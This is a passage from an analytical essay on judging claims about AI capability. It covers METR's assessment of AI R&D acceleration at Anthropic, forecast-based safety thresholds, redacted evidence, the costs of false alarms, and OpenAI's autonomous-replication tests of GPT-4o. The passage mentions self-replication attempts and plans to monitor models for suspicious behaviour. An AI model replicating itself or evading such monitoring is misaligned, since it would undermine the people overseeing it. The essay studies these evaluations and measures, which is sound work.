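| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | about 2 times |

Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the index alone is not enough to tell whether Anthropic had passed a factor of two. The team's overall judgement also drew on evidence readers cannot see. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It estimated, much more tentatively, that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October.

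Outsiders had a further disadvantage because they saw only released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI repeatedly improving AI), points out that someone looking only at those models could reasonably have concluded that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models made that conclusion hard to maintain. A claim about the best AI can therefore be out of date before the public knows that a better model exists.

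### From observed to expected ability

On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. One day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that the company did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the research is heading.

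This change weakens the usual argument from inability. Under a rule based only on observation, a company can keep working without extra protection while its current model fails the relevant tests. Anthropic's rule may require the company to act even if that model fails every test, because the company expects a later model to pass. Anyone arguing that protection can wait must now show that no model will gain the ability before the protection is ready, which requires a forecast as well as a test.

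Anthropic had good reason to adopt such a rule, because under a rule that required proof of faster progress, the safety work could start too late. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the work behind it is finished. On 2 November, the company added an admission to its filing that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration until after it had happened.

But forecasts are harder to check than test results. The filing doesn't specify which future models it means, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Past forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the material it had METR remove from the public assessment, so outsiders cannot test the reasoning behind the decision.

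METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is plausible, since competitors would value a detailed account of how to do AI research faster. But it would also apply to almost any strong evidence of acceleration, so the public is likely to see less of a finding the more important it is.

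METR could at least disclose where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from this how much they are taking on trust, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. Some of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand the full report, which would let a second group examine the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

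Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version, concluded from the public report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate, but given the range of results from the index, it depends heavily on trusting METR's judgement of the hidden evidence.

### The cost of assuming the worst

Claims of inability are fragile, but assuming that a model can do anything tests have not ruled out would leave a developer with no way to decide which dangers to work on first. No test can try every prompt, tool and combination of steps, so almost nothing is ever fully ruled out.

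The rule would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a company tests each new model for 20 dangers, and each test wrongly raises an alarm one time in 20. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, for each model. Each alarm takes specialists' time away from more likely dangers, and safeguards added in response can block legitimate work, such as a biologist's questions about a virus.

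Repeated false alarms make people less willing to believe the next warning. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and critics accused it of exaggerating the danger. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay itself did little harm, but the episode gave sceptics an example to cite against later warnings about much more capable models.

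A more workable approach is to weigh how burdensome a precaution is against the harm a mistake would cause. Some of the precautions Anthropic plans to take after it meets its threshold are worth having even if its forecast proves wrong. According to Zinner, these include recording critical AI development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models, and systematically testing models for misalignment. Stopping development would be far more burdensome, so it needs stronger evidence than a failure to rule something out. Anthropic's policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but the company says it cannot commit to following those alone.

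### A claim that readers can check

Caution is easier to direct when a claim of inability is specific. A common vague claim is "AI cannot copy itself and survive without human help." OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o support a narrower version:

In tests that OpenAI published in August 2024, GPT-4o, working as an agent with tools, completed some steps of autonomous replication but failed the full tasks in all 100 trials. If GPT-4o completed even one full task without human help, using these tools or better ones, that would disprove the claim that it cannot do them. The result does not cover later models.

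This version adds the test conditions to what Bowman's rule already requires, and a reader in December 2026 can see that the result is more than two years old. The number of trials also lets the reader estimate how often the model might succeed. If GPT-4o had a 3% chance of success each time, it would fail all of 100 independent trials about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o's chance of success was below about 3% under those conditions, but it doesn't rule out a success in thousands of trials.
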